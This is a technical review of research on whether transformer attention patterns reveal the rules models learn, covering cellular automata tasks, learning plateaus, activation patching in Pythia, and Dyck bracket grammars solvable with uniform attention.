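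In another version of the model, trained with an exact neighbour average computed by hand as its attention matrix, each cell's vector contains information about its own block only. Testing all 512 blocks therefore covers every possible grid, and this version passed. The same test proves less when the model computes its own attention, because the weights can depend on a block's position and on cells elsewhere in the grid. If a little weight falls outside the block, the same block could produce different results in different surroundings. A complete check would then have to cover all $2^{256}$ grids, or about $10^{77}$.

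The author's conclusion seems right for random 16 by 16 grids, but it rests mainly on the error-free games. The matrix and the probes help explain how the model succeeds. The conclusion doesn't extend to larger grids, because the model learns a separate position vector for every cell and has none for the cells a larger grid would add.

### How the pattern forms during training

The Game of Life model made little progress for a long time and then suddenly succeeded. Its attention matrix was spread widely at first, and training sped up once parts of the pattern were in place.

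*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) studies the same kind of jump in a simpler task. The model reads 16 numbers and outputs the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17, so every output after the first should attend to exactly two inputs. In a one-layer, one-head model, the share of attention on the correct positions rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8. It was already rising while the loss was still almost flat, so an expected pattern can begin to form before a model can do the task.

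In a more extreme case, they froze the embeddings and the query and key weights from a trained model and restarted the later layers from random values. At that point the network had the correct attention matrix but could not yet add, which is the possibility critics of the Game of Life post had in mind. The restarted network then learned much faster than one trained from scratch, with no real plateau. Freezing a trained MLP instead gave no such benefit. Finding the right positions was the slow part of this task, so in ordinary training a nearly complete pattern is a good sign that the rest has been learned or soon will be.

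Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used a task in which every output has its own expected pattern. The input is 16 random bits and the output is another 16. A fixed matrix $A$ of zeros and ones, with three ones in each row, determines which input bits count towards each output bit:

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{16} A_{ij}\, x_j \bmod 2$$

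If a row of $A$ has ones in columns 2, 7 and 11, the corresponding output is 1 when an odd number of those three input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The output should attend to bits 2, 7 and 11, so the ones in $A$ mark where attention is expected. Uniform attention over the 16 input bits would put 3/16 of its weight, about 19%, on those three.

Shortcuts are unusually hard to find here. Knowing two of the three bits doesn't help predict whether the total is odd or even, because the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A model that uses only some of the right positions therefore does no better than chance. A fixed offset, which explained much of the apparent success of BERT's adjective and adverb heads, doesn't work either, because the positions differ arbitrarily from row to row.

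The team trained a one-layer transformer with eight heads. Its total loss fell in a series of sudden drops, each from a single output bit as the model learned one row of $A$. The team also plotted the heads during one drop, between training steps 2,500 and 3,000. The entropy of two heads fell sharply at the same time as the loss. Their attention had been roughly uniform, and afterwards they jointly showed the correct pattern for that row. Models with other random seeds learned the rows in a different order and at different times.

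This is stronger evidence than a match in a finished model, because the rows act as controls for one another. Partway through training, the same network has learned some rows and not others, and in the plotted case the pattern appeared just as the model learned the row. The diffuse attention before that point is less certain, because the team averaged the attention weights over a batch of inputs before computing entropy, which can make a sharp head look diffuse. The sharp attention afterward is safer evidence, since the average can be sharp only if most of the individual matrices agree.

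Timing alone doesn't show that attention was holding the model back, so Baherwani and colleagues tested this by giving the correct positions a bonus during training. They added $c A_{ij}$ to each score before the softmax, which multiplies the weight of a correct position by $e^c$ relative to the others. With the bonus, the linear-map models learned smoothly and almost at once. The effect was clearest with eight ones per row instead of three, where ordinary training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps but models with the bonus converged in under 1,000. The method was adapted from Gopalani and Hu, who had multiplied the weights at the correct positions directly and found that a factor of 10 shortened the plateau, while factors of 0.2 and 0.5 lengthened it.

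The bonus shows that this pattern is enough for fast learning, but not that every successful model must use it. MLP-Mixer, which has no attention and combines positions through a fixed learned matrix, learned the linear map about ten times faster than the transformer.

With 8 input bits, models learned maps of every density. With 16, learning was hardest when about half the entries in each row were ones. With 32, models almost always failed to learn the map within 10,000 steps, unless each row contained a single one or all ones. In the all-ones case, every output depends equally on every input bit, so the correct rule predicts uniform attention, and a uniform matrix is not a sign of failure.

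Sequence length also mattered. The team trained four-layer models on one-dimensional automata with four colours, 256 possible rules and 16 steps per sequence. The expected pattern is always a window of three cells in the previous step, but in wider automata that window is a smaller share of the tokens. With 512 cells per step, a sequence has 8,192 tokens, and uniform attention from the last token would put 0.04% of its weight on the window. Models trained on automata of that width made no progress in 10,000 training steps. With a bonus on the correct window, the plateau lasted only about 100 training steps, regardless of the automaton's width.

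### Transplanting attention matrices into earlier language models

Baherwani and colleagues then looked for the same process in Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints, which are copies saved throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. Because ordinary text has no matrix $A$ to predict the attention, they took their reference attention matrices from the first checkpoint at which a model could do a task.

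In one task, the prompt contains a string followed by the same string without its last token, and the model must supply that token. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token typically jumped between one checkpoint and the next. In one model, two heads changed over the same interval from roughly uniform attention to a previous-token pattern and a copying pattern, which together make up an induction circuit.

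To find out whether attention explained the jump, the team used patching, which replaces part of one run with the same part recorded in another. They gave both checkpoints the same prompt. In the earlier one they replaced a head's attention matrix $A$ with the later checkpoint's matrix $A'$, but kept the earlier head's value vectors $V$:

$$A V \;\rightarrow\; A' V$$

They patched one head at a time, ranked the heads by how much the probability of the correct token rose, and then patched the top 16 together. This recovered most of the improvement, and patching fewer heads recovered less. The results were similar when models had to complete a repeated word, continue a numbered list, or name the right person in a sentence about Mary and John. In the last task, the head they plotted had already put considerable weight on "John" and later moved most of it to "Mary", the correct answer, so its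 attention did not change from diffuse to sharp.

The earlier checkpoints could evidently use the right information once their attention pointed to it, which fits the idea that attention was the bottleneck. But the patch also helps a lot, because the later checkpoint computed its matrices on the same prompt, so the matrix of a copying head already marks where the answer is. Any earlier model that could copy a token it attended to would then improve.

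The selection of heads probably exaggerates the effect too. The team ranked the heads on the same prompt they used to show the effect. Before ranking, they discarded heads whose attention to the first token had increased from every position, since these seemed to be turning into attention sinks. They also checked whether different copying prompts selected the same heads in the 410-million-parameter models. The sets overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for random sets, but for one seed the overlap was only 1.4 times the random level. The selection is therefore not arbitrary, but it depends quite heavily on the prompt.

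### Predicting attention when the rule is new

In the linear-map task, a network learns one fixed rule, and its attention can be the same for every input. Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026) set a harder problem in *Spatial Induction Heads*. Each sequence comes from a different automaton, and the model must continue it after seeing only the first few steps. The researchers worked out a two-layer circuit that could do this, derived the attention patterns it would need, and looked for them in trained two-layer transformers.

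Rule 110, an elementary automaton capable of universal computation, illustrates the prediction. Its table is:

| Left, centre and right cells | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state of the centre cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model reads each step from left to right, and at cell $z$ it has to predict cell $z+1$ of the same step. That cell depends on cells $z$, $z+1$ and $z+2$ of the previous step, at offsets 0, 1 and 2 from $z$. The model must also use cell $z$ later as an example of the rule, so it has to store the neighbourhood that produced it, at offsets −1, 0 and 1. The first layer should therefore gather four cells from the previous step, at offsets −1, 0, 1 and 2. This pattern is more distinctive than the symmetrical three-cell window that the rule table alone would suggest.

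The main experiments on elementary automata used a ring of 16 cells, with a separator token between steps. The four cells usually lie 18, 17, 16 and 15 tokens back, but the distances change near the ends of a row, where the ring wraps around. From the last cell, for example, the cell at offset 1 is 32 tokens back. A head that always attended a fixed number of tokens back would attend to the wrong token there.

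The second-layer head should attend to all earlier cells that arose from the same neighbourhood as the next cell. If that neighbourhood is 110, these cells are all 1 under Rule 110, so the model should predict 1. Their positions change from one sequence to another, so a fixed stripe or band could not match them consistently.

The team also used random automata, in which a neighbourhood only determines the probability of each next state. The best prediction then comes from counting. If neighbourhood $c$ has occurred $n_c$ times and state $y$ has followed it $n_{c,y}$ times, the probability of $y$ in an automaton with $V$ states is

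$$P(y \mid c) = \frac{n_{c,y} + 1}{n_c + V}$$

under the assumption that all probabilities were equally likely at the start. With two states, a neighbourhood that has occurred five times and produced a 1 four times gives a probability of 5/7, or about 0.71. A head that attends equally to the five precedents computes the raw proportion, 4/5, and one extra token with a suitable weight can supply the correction. The ideal head is thus uniform over the matching cells, and its entropy grows as more of them accumulate.

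#### Accuracy on unseen rules

To keep the test rules separate from the training rules, the team grouped the 256 elementary rules into 88 families of rules related by reflection or by swapping 0 and 1, and put each whole family into training, validation or testing. This left 203 rules for training and 25 for testing, and no test rule had a mirror image in the training data. The team also made sure that every neighbourhood appeared in the part of each test sequence that the model saw first.

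When the models continued the sequences from their own predictions, they got at least 99.99% of cells right on elementary automata, one-dimensional automata with three states, and a 6 by 6 grid with five-cell neighbourhoods. When given the true history at every step, they predicted at least 99.89% of sequences without error. On random automata, their probabilities differed from the ideal counts by less than 0.005 nats on average. A few errors in a thousand sequences are still failures by Springer's standard, but the models had clearly learned to infer rules and not just memorised the ones in training.

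#### Attention mass and its chance level

The team measured attention mass, the total weight on the predicted cells, across 20,000 test sequences. Both layers put substantial mass on those cells in all three settings. The same figure can be strong or weak evidence depending on the chance level, which varies widely between tasks and even between layers of one model.

| Task and comparison | Predicted positions | Mass under uniform attention |
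|---|---|---|
| Game of Life, 16 by 16 grid | 9 of 256 cells | 3.5% |
| Linear map, input bits only | 3 of 16 bits | 19% |
| Elementary automaton, first layer, all visible tokens | 4 of 69 to 168 tokens | 5.8% to 2.4% |
| Elementary automaton, first layer, previous step only | 4 of 16 cells | 25% |
| Elementary automaton, second layer, if all neighbourhoods are equally common | 1 in 8 earlier cells | about 12% |

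A first-layer head that had learned only to attend to the previous step, without finding the right cells in it, would still score 25%. A mass of 30% would therefore be weak evidence that the head had found the neighbourhood, even though it is far above the 2.4% baseline. The second layer has a similar problem because some automata quickly fill up with zeros. Almost every earlier cell then matches the neighbourhood 000, and even uniform attention scores highly. A fair comparison has to compute the chance level separately for each prediction.

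#### Masking and probes

High attention mass doesn't show that a model uses what it attends to. Kazemian and colleagues therefore masked the predicted cells by setting their attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest of the row to sum to 1, and measured accuracy again. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen cells, taken from the same time step as the predicted cells in the first layer and from earlier cells with non-matching neighbourhoods in the second. Masking the predicted cells reduced accuracy in all three settings, while masking random cells had little effect.

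The control is important because any masking creates attention rows unlike those the model normally produces, and this alone could cause errors. However, it matches only the number of masked cells, not the amount of attention removed. If a head puts 80% of its weight on the four predicted cells, masking four random cells instead may remove only a few percent. Some of the difference in accuracy could therefore come from the size of the disturbance. The result still rules out the possibility that the model attends to the predicted cells without using them.

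The team used linear probes to test the order of the computation in two kinds of model it had trained. One has a separate first-layer head for each offset and no MLP in that layer, so the neighbourhood should be readable directly after attention. The other has a single first-layer head, which blends the cells together, and an MLP that must separate them again, so the neighbourhood should become readable only after the MLP. The probe results matched both predictions, and the probabilities of the next state were readable after the second attention layer, as the theory requires. In the single-head model, the first attention matrix shows the right cells but not the MLP step that makes their contents usable.

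Together, these results support the positive inference much better than the Game of Life picture does. The theory predicted an unusual set of four cells and a second pattern that changes with every sequence, so the models are unlikely to match both by accident. Their accuracy on new rules shows independently that they learned the task, and masking links that accuracy to the predicted cells.

The set-up favoured the predicted solution, though. The models had exactly the two layers the circuit needs, and one version had exactly one first-layer head for each offset. This left fewer alternatives than in a large language model, whose many heads and layers could divide the same work differently.

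### The right pattern without an exact rule

Guo and Liu found similar attention in models that made more mistakes. Their models also had to infer an unseen rule, from eight frames of an 8 by 8 grid. One model summarises each cell's neighbourhood within a frame, then uses two attention layers to infer which neighbourhood led to which outcome. It can do this by attending from each cell to the same cell in the previous frame. With 512 cells in memory, uniform attention would give that cell a weight of 0.002. In three trained models, the strongest head gave it between 0.39 and 0.47. The final layer's best match was correct more than 99.5% of the time, if we assume that the model pairs each outcome with the frame before it.

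The three models completed only 96%, 91% and 80% of the test sequences without error, although anyone judging by the numbers above would conclude that all three had learned to infer the rule. When the first eight frames contained only one example of a situation, the models got its outcome wrong between 7% and 23% of the time, but they made no errors when there were 17 or more examples. Their attention was too soft, with an average largest weight of only 0.14 to 0.18, which meant that many near matches could outweigh a single exact one.

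In a version without position vectors, attention to the previous frame stayed at the uniform level, and the model completed only about 15% of sequences. In this design, the attention pattern distinguishes models that usually infer the rule from those that usually don't, but it cannot show whether a model is exactly right or only nearly right, which was the issue in the Game of Life dispute.

The pattern can also differ between equally successful models. In another experiment, Guo and Liu trained three copies of a model whose memory stored each frame together with the next one. The copies differed only in their random seeds, and all were exact or very nearly so. In two of them, the memory entry that received the most attention was the matching past situation for 99.9% of predictions. In the third, this was true for only 32% of predictions, yet the model completed every test sequence perfectly.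 Its earlier attention layer may have moved the evidence to other positions before the final layer read it. A researcher who had trained only that copy would probably have rejected the expected pattern, and might well have concluded that the model had not learned the rule.

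## Models that learn a bracket grammar without the expected pattern

Guo and Liu's third copy followed its rule perfectly, although its attention mostly missed the expected entry. In research on bracket grammars, some trained transformers also match brackets well with attention that looks nothing like the expected pattern, and there is a proof that even uniform attention can be enough for the task.

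A Dyck language is the set of all correctly nested strings of brackets, using a fixed number of bracket types. With two types, the language includes "[()]" but not "[(])". The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open. Most experiments limit the depth. For example, Dyck-(2,4) has two bracket types and a maximum depth of four.

A simple program can parse these strings with a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at one end. The program puts each opening bracket on top and removes the top one whenever a bracket closes. After "([]", only "(" remains, so the next closing bracket must be ")". Because the top of the stack always determines which closing bracket is legal, each position would naturally be expected to attend to the opening bracket on top of the stack at that point.

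### The stack-like pattern

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, reported this pattern in two-layer transformers with four heads per layer. They trained the models on strings of 2 to 50 brackets to predict every legal next bracket. They called a model's second-layer attention compatible with a stack if, at each closing bracket they tested, at least one head gave its largest weight to the correct opening bracket. Models that read a special starting token before each string were perfectly compatible at the training lengths. With two bracket types, these models also predicted correctly at every position in 93% of strings of 76 to 100 brackets and 59% of strings of 102 to 126.

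In the same study, models without the starting token had almost no compatibility with the expected pattern on two bracket types, even on strings of 40 to 50 brackets, where their accuracy was close to perfect. Their accuracy fell to 15% at 76 to 100 brackets and to almost zero beyond that. The missing pattern therefore coincided with poor generalisation to longer strings, although the missing token could have caused both.

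Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, showed how two layers could produce the pattern. They set a maximum depth partly because natural sentences rarely nest clauses inside one another more than three deep. In their construction, the first layer attends uniformly to everything so far, counting each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. At position $i$, the average is the depth $d_i$ divided by $i$. An MLP turns this into a vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ that matches another position's vector best when the two depths are equal. The second layer then computes the score

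$$s_{ij} = 20D^2\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j + 2o_j + \frac{j}{n}$$

where $D$ is the maximum depth, $n$ is the length of the string and $o_j$ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The first term favours brackets at the same depth, the second favours opening brackets and the third favours recent ones. In "[()", the depths are 1, 2 and 1, so the final bracket attends to "[".

The first of the two layers in this solution has a uniform attention matrix. Someone who saw only that layer might think it was untrained, but it does the counting that the second layer relies on.

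### Matched pairs must cancel

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether models must use the stack-like pattern. By "myopic" they mean methods that examine one component, such as an attention matrix, in isolation. They analysed two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth, and worked out what the second layer must do to predict perfectly at every length.

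Their answer is that matched pairs must cancel. The pair "()" in "[()" has no bearing on what may come next, so its two brackets should together add nothing to the second layer's attention output. If $o$ and $c$ are a matching opening and closing bracket, and $q$ is a closing bracket that attends to them, then

$$e^{s_{qo}}\,\bar{v}_o + e^{s_{qc}}\,\bar{v}_c = 0$$

where $\bar{v}$ is a value vector after subtracting its mean. The softmax denominator doesn't matter here, because the layer rescales the total to a fixed length afterwards. The two value vectors must therefore point in opposite directions. The ratio between the two attention weights must also be the same whichever closing bracket is attending, which gives the balance condition:

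$$s_{qo} - s_{qc} = s_{q'o} - s_{q'c} \quad \text{for all closing brackets } q \text{ and } q'$$

The table shows a worked example, "[()", from the position of its last bracket. Suppose "[" has the value vector $a$, "(" has $b$, ")" has $-b$, and the starting token has the zero vector.

| Token | Value vector | Uniform weight | Stack-like weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ¼ | 0 |
| [ | $a$ | ¼ | 1 |
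| ( | $b$ | ¼ | 0 |
| ) | $-b$ | ¼ | 0 |
| Head's output | | $a/4$ | $a$ |

Both outputs point in the direction of $a$, so they become identical once the layer rescales them. The MLP can then identify "]" as the only valid next closing bracket. Adding matched pairs shrinks the uniform average, to $a/10$ for "[()()()()", but the rescaling removes this difference too.

Uniform attention leaves more work for the MLP than stack-like attention, which would pick out the most recent unclosed bracket itself. In "([()", two brackets are still open, and the head's output mixes the vectors for both. The residual stream supplies the current depth, 2, so the MLP has to pick out the bracket that opened at depth 2, which is "[".

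The balance condition allows many other patterns. It doesn't fix how much weight an open bracket gets relative to the matched pairs, so "[" could receive 5% of the weight or 95%. A closing bracket could get three times the weight of its partner if its value vector were a third as long. An attention matrix alone can't show whether a model satisfies the condition, because cancellation also depends on the value vectors.

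#### Why the pairs have to cancel

The proof resembles the pumping lemma, a standard argument in computer science that repeats part of a string to expose the limits of a simple machine. Take a string that ends in a closing bracket while another bracket is still open, and insert $\beta$ copies of some matched pair. The correct closing bracket stays the same. If the attention output was $v$ before the insertion and each pair leaves a remainder $r$, the rescaled output becomes

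$$\frac{v+\beta r}{\lVert v+\beta r\rVert} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert} \quad \text{as } \beta \to \infty$$

The remainder $r$ depends on the inserted pair and the last bracket, but not on which bracket is still open. Unless $r = 0$, a string that needs "]" and a string that needs ")" give the MLP almost the same input once enough pairs are inserted, so it can't predict the correct bracket for both.

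With enough extra pairs, even small remainders outweigh $v$. Suppose $v$ has length 1 and each pair leaves a remainder of length 0.1 at right angles to $v$. After rescaling, the part that comes from $v$ has length 0.71 with 10 extra pairs, 0.10 with 100 and 0.01 with 1,000.

Real models train on strings of limited length, so Wen and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If a model is nearly optimal on strings of length $N$, each pair's remainder is at most a constant divided by $N$, relative to the output on a short reference string. A model must therefore cancel each pair more closely to be nearly optimal on longer strings.

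#### Uniform attention in both layers

Uniform attention satisfies the balance condition because all its scores are equal. Wen and colleagues used this to prove (Corollary 1) that a two-layer transformer can generate a Dyck language at any length with uniform attention in both layers and no position information. The transformer needs only a causal mask and a starting token.

The starting token lets the first layer recover the depth. Without it, "[" and "[[" would produce the same average, although their depths are 1 and 2. With it, the brackets make up 1/2 of the average in the first string and 2/3 in the second, and the starting token makes up the rest. Dividing the brackets' share by the starting token's share gives the correct depths, 1 and 2. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) also proves that a causal mask and a starting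 token are enough to compute position and depth.

Wen and colleagues confirmed the idea in practice by training models with attention fixed to be uniform, which reached more than 99% accuracy. Uniform attention can support several computations, and bracket matching is a striking example because its textbook solution depends on finding a single position.

### What ordinary training produces

Wen and colleagues also trained models, because a proof that a solution exists doesn't show that training will find it. The models had two layers with one head each, and were trained on Dyck-(2,4) strings of fewer than 28 brackets. When a string ended in a closing bracket, every model predicted that bracket correctly at least 97% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing at random between the two closing brackets. Most of the second-layer attention matrices they plotted weren't stack-like, and the patterns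 changed with the random seed and with whether the model had position information.

To measure these differences, the team compared pairs of attention matrices by summing the squared differences between their entries:

$$\text{Variation}(A, A') = \sum_{i,j} (A_{ij} - A'_{ij})^2$$

On the string "]](((())))", the variation between the models' attention matrices, averaged over 40 random initialisations, was 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for models without it. Pairs of random attention matrices averaged 2.85. If all the models had learned the exact stack-like pattern, the variation would have been zero.

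Variation can exceed the figure for random matrices, though. Random rows spread their weight widely, so two of them over ten positions typically differ by less than 0.2. Two rows that each concentrate on a different position differ by 2. A total of 2.20 could therefore come from complete disagreement in about one row or from modest differences in all of them. Variation was much higher for unfinished strings, at 11.92 with position information and 14.51 without it. Some of those models attended mostly to the current position and others mostly to the start.

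When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer so that it supplied only type and depth, variation between seeds on the original string fell to 0.24. But most of the attention matrices they plotted from these models were not stack-like, and changing the learning rate or the way the first layer encoded depth produced different patterns. Reproducing an attention matrix across seeds is therefore not enough to show that it reflects the grammar.

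Wen and colleagues also trained three-layer models on languages with two or three bracket types and maximum depths of four or eight. Across seeds, the average variation was at most 0.23 in the first layer, between 5 and 9 in the second, and between 23 and 26 in the third. First-layer attention was close to uniform, as in Yao's construction, but this is only weak evidence of depth counting.

#### Balance and longer strings

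The models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. The grammar's rule applies to strings of any length, so the models had learned it only in part. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that a model can learn a grammar without the expected pattern, although the models did handle new strings of familiar length.

Wen and colleagues measured how far each model was from balance by dividing the remainder of a matched pair by the output on a short reference string. Models with a constrained first layer did better on long strings when this ratio was lower. The team then trained models with an extra penalty for any change in their predictions for a string when up to four nested, matched pairs were put in front of it. This reduced the imbalance and improved accuracy on long strings.

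In this setting, balance seems to predict generalisation better than stack-like attention does. But the evidence is limited. When the team repeated the experiment on unfinished strings, imbalance no longer predicted accuracy, although the penalty still helped.

### Clear patterns that have nothing to do with the task

The reverse mistake is also possible. Wen and colleagues trained transformers to copy each token of a Dyck string to the same position in the output. This needs no information from other positions, because the residual stream can carry each token through.

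Some heads developed tidy patterns anyway. In one four-layer model with more than 96% accuracy, a head in the second layer attended to one kind of bracket and a head in the third attended to closing brackets. A one-layer model with more than 90% accuracy attended almost only to closing brackets. Someone who saw these matrices without knowing that the task was copying might conclude that the models were parsing the brackets. Not every pattern was misleading, since some heads in other copying models attended to their own position, which solves the task.

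A single weight matrix also may not reveal which function the whole model computes. Wen and colleagues proved that a sufficiently large transformer with random weights almost certainly contains a close approximation of any given smaller one, which can be obtained by setting the right weights to zero. Two models that compute different functions can be pruned this way from the same large network and still share an identical copy of any one weight matrix. Because the theorem concerns carefully pruned random networks, it shows that this ambiguity is possible, but not that it is common in trained models.

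### How far the result extends

The uniform-attention proof relies on generous assumptions. Its second layer has a six-layer MLP instead of the usual two-layer one, although Wen and colleagues think a smaller one would probably suffice. Their transformer also rescales the attention output before adding it to the residual stream, whereas a standard GPT layer adds the two before rescaling. After "[" and 100 matched pairs, the uniform average is only $a/202$, and it shrinks further relative to the current token's vector as the string grows. The balance condition is still necessary in a standard layer, but it no longer guarantees correct predictions at every length.

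The assumption about the first layer is less of a problem because, as Wen and colleagues point out, a larger or less constrained model can contain the same solutions and many more. But this shows only what a model could learn, and the negative inference depends on how often successful models lack the expected pattern.

Later experiments suggest that this frequency varies greatly between settings. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer, one-head models on Dyck-(20,10). These resembled Yao's construction, with broad attention in the first layer and attention to the top of the stack in the second. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, used the same kind of model and language. The second layer put at least 98% of its attention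 on the top of the stack, compared with about 1.3% under uniform attention. Blocking that connection in models of harder Dyck languages destroyed their accuracy on distant brackets. A model trained from one additional seed did about as well, but its specialised attention was in the first layer.

The number of bracket types and depths might explain some of the difference. Wen's construction gives each combination of type and depth its own direction in the value vectors. Dyck-(2,4) needs 8 directions, which fit easily into vectors of 50 numbers. Dyck-(20,10) needs 200, but the models of Friedman's and Sharma's groups used vectors of only 16 to 64 numbers. A stack-like head has to pass on only one bracket at a time, so it needs less space. None of these studies tested this explanation, and it can't fully account for the difference, because Ebrahimi's models learned the stack-like pattern with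 vectors of 256 numbers and at most four bracket types.

Friedman's group also found that a model can still show the expected pattern when it starts to make errors. Their models were perfect on new strings with familiar structures but only about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than those in training. In some of the errors, the correct bracket still had the largest weight, but too much weight went to other positions. Putting all the attention weight on the top-scoring position made the model slightly more accurate on deep strings. Ebrahimi's compatibility test checks only the largest weight, so it would miss this problem.

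*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) interprets Wen's result as showing that unbalanced attention works at limited depth but may fail on very long strings. It also translates a one-layer, one-head model into a short program that matches the model's outputs with an accuracy of 1.00. The model had learned a language with one bracket type and a maximum depth of two. Attention in the program depends only on the identity of each token, so it gives all earlier opening brackets the same weight and can't single out the top of the stack. It doesn't need to, because with one bracket type every closing bracket is the same.

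This example also shows that a model can be understandable without stack-like attention. Wen and colleagues write that the challenges they raise "do not contradict" research that traces a particular model's circuits, the components that jointly carry out a task. They accept that interpretable patterns can emerge, but suggest that these may be infrequent.

Researchers have since looked for bracket circuits in models trained on ordinary text. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports one in a small language model but leaves open how it relates to the textbook algorithm. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, cite Wen's result as a reason to identify the circuit by intervening on the model. They traced bracket matching in Pythia-1B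 to 26 of its 144 heads and MLPs. Ten of the 26 are MLPs, which have no attention matrix, and five of those help update the model's record of the stack. Removing the directions that encode this record from the components that write it reduced accuracy on closing brackets from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at about 60%.

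## What a model can compute with uniform attention

A head with uniform attention outputs the average of the value vectors it can see, and some tasks need exactly that. In the bracket models that Wen and colleagues analysed, matched pairs cancelled in the average. Counting works even more simply. Suppose a head reads five steps, +1, +1, −1, +1 and −1, and copies each one as its value. Every step gets a weight of 0.2, so the output is

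$$0.2\,(1 + 1 - 1 + 1 - 1) = 0.2$$

Multiplying by the number of steps gives the sum, 1. The featureless matrix is the expected pattern for this task, because a sharp head that attended to a single step would leave out the other four.

### Running totals

In a causal model, a uniform head divides each running total by the position, as in the bracket construction by Yao and colleagues. In the example, the sum is 1 after both three steps and five, but the average falls from 0.33 to 0.2. A later MLP can correct for this if it has access to the position. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler fix, a padding token at the start that adds nothing to the sum but takes the remaining attention. If no sequence is longer than $T$ steps, the padding token at step $t$ gets $2T - t$ times the weight of a real token, so every real token has a weight of $1/(2T)$.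 With $T = 5$, that weight is 0.1, and the output is 0.1 after both three steps and five.

Liu and colleagues studied how shallow transformers can simulate finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states that change state with each input symbol. Following an automaton symbol by symbol would take one layer per symbol, but averaging allows solutions with far fewer layers. For example, one layer is enough to determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Attention supplies the count, and the MLP computes whether it is odd. In their construction, the MLP stores the answer for every possible count, so longer strings need a wider MLP.

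A walk along a corridor is harder because the sum of the steps doesn't always give the walker's position. In a corridor of three cells, numbered 0 to 2, a walker starts in cell 0 and stays put when a step would hit a wall. The five steps above end in cell 1, which matches their sum. The steps +1, +1, +1, −1 also end in cell 1, but they sum to 2 because the sum counts the third step, which hit the wall. The correct method is to start from the walker's last visit to an end cell and add only the steps since then.

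Liu and colleagues prove that the running totals are enough to find that visit. A model searches back from the end for the shortest stretch in which the totals take as many different values as there are cells. If the highest total in that stretch came after the lowest, the walker was at the right-hand wall when the total was highest. Otherwise, the walker was at the left-hand wall when the total was lowest. In the example, the totals are 1, 2, 3 and 2. The 3 came after the 1, so the walker was in cell 2 after the third step, and one step back leads to cell 1. The method takes two attention layers, one to compute the totals by averaging and one with sharp attention to find the visit.

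The group also trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. With enough layers, the best of 20 training runs for each automaton reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of that length. In one successful model of the corridor automaton, the group found a head with uniform attention in the first layer and two heads in the fourth that picked out recent visits to the left and right walls.

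This resembles the two-layer proof, but the authors don't claim that the network follows it. They show only a few heads, and a uniform head in the first layer could have learned nothing. The errors of the models trained on odd and even counts are better evidence. A model that counts first and then looks up the remainder should fail on counts that were rare in training. The models did fail in this way when the proportion of ones moved away from the 50% used in training. Their accuracy also fell sharply on longer strings. A recurrent network, which updates a single state symbol by symbol, made no errors in either test.

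### When uniform attention rules out a rule

Uniform attention makes some rules impossible to compute. Consider a one-layer model without a causal mask that adds a token vector $e(t_j)$ and a position vector $p_j$ at each position $j$. If token $t$ occurs $n_t$ times among $n$ positions, a uniform head outputs

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} W_V\big(e(t_j) + p_j\big) = W_V\Big(\sum_t \frac{n_t}{n}\,e(t) + \bar{p}\Big)$$

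where $\bar{p}$ is the average position vector, which is the same for every input. The output therefore depends only on how often each token occurs. More uniform heads don't help, because they all start from the same average.

Under Rule 110, the second cell has different next states in the four-cell rings 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 0. The cell is 0 in both rings, but its neighbourhood is 100 in the first, so it should stay 0, and 001 in the second, so it should become 1. At that cell, the model has only the cell's state, its position and a count of one live cell. These are the same for both rings, so an MLP of any width after the attention layer gives the same output for both. In this setting, an exactly uniform matrix proves that the model does not compute the rule.

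The same argument excludes the Game of Life, because a cell's next state depends on the number of live cells nearby rather than in the whole grid. The argument doesn't exclude rules that depend only on the overall count, such as whether most cells are alive.

Small changes to the setting remove the barrier. The table shows what attention passes on for each ring.

| Setting | Output for 1, 0, 0, 0 | Output for 0, 0, 1, 0 |
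|---|---|---|
| One uniform layer, no mask | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One layer with weights 0.26, 0.25, 0.24, 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Two uniform layers with a causal mask, read at the last cell | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| One uniform layer after an MLP that gives each cell its own coordinate | (0.25, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.25, 0) |

In the second row, weights between 0.24 and 0.26 separate the two rings, though most people would call them uniform from a plot. A later MLP with large weights could amplify the difference. The proof applies only when the weights are exactly equal.

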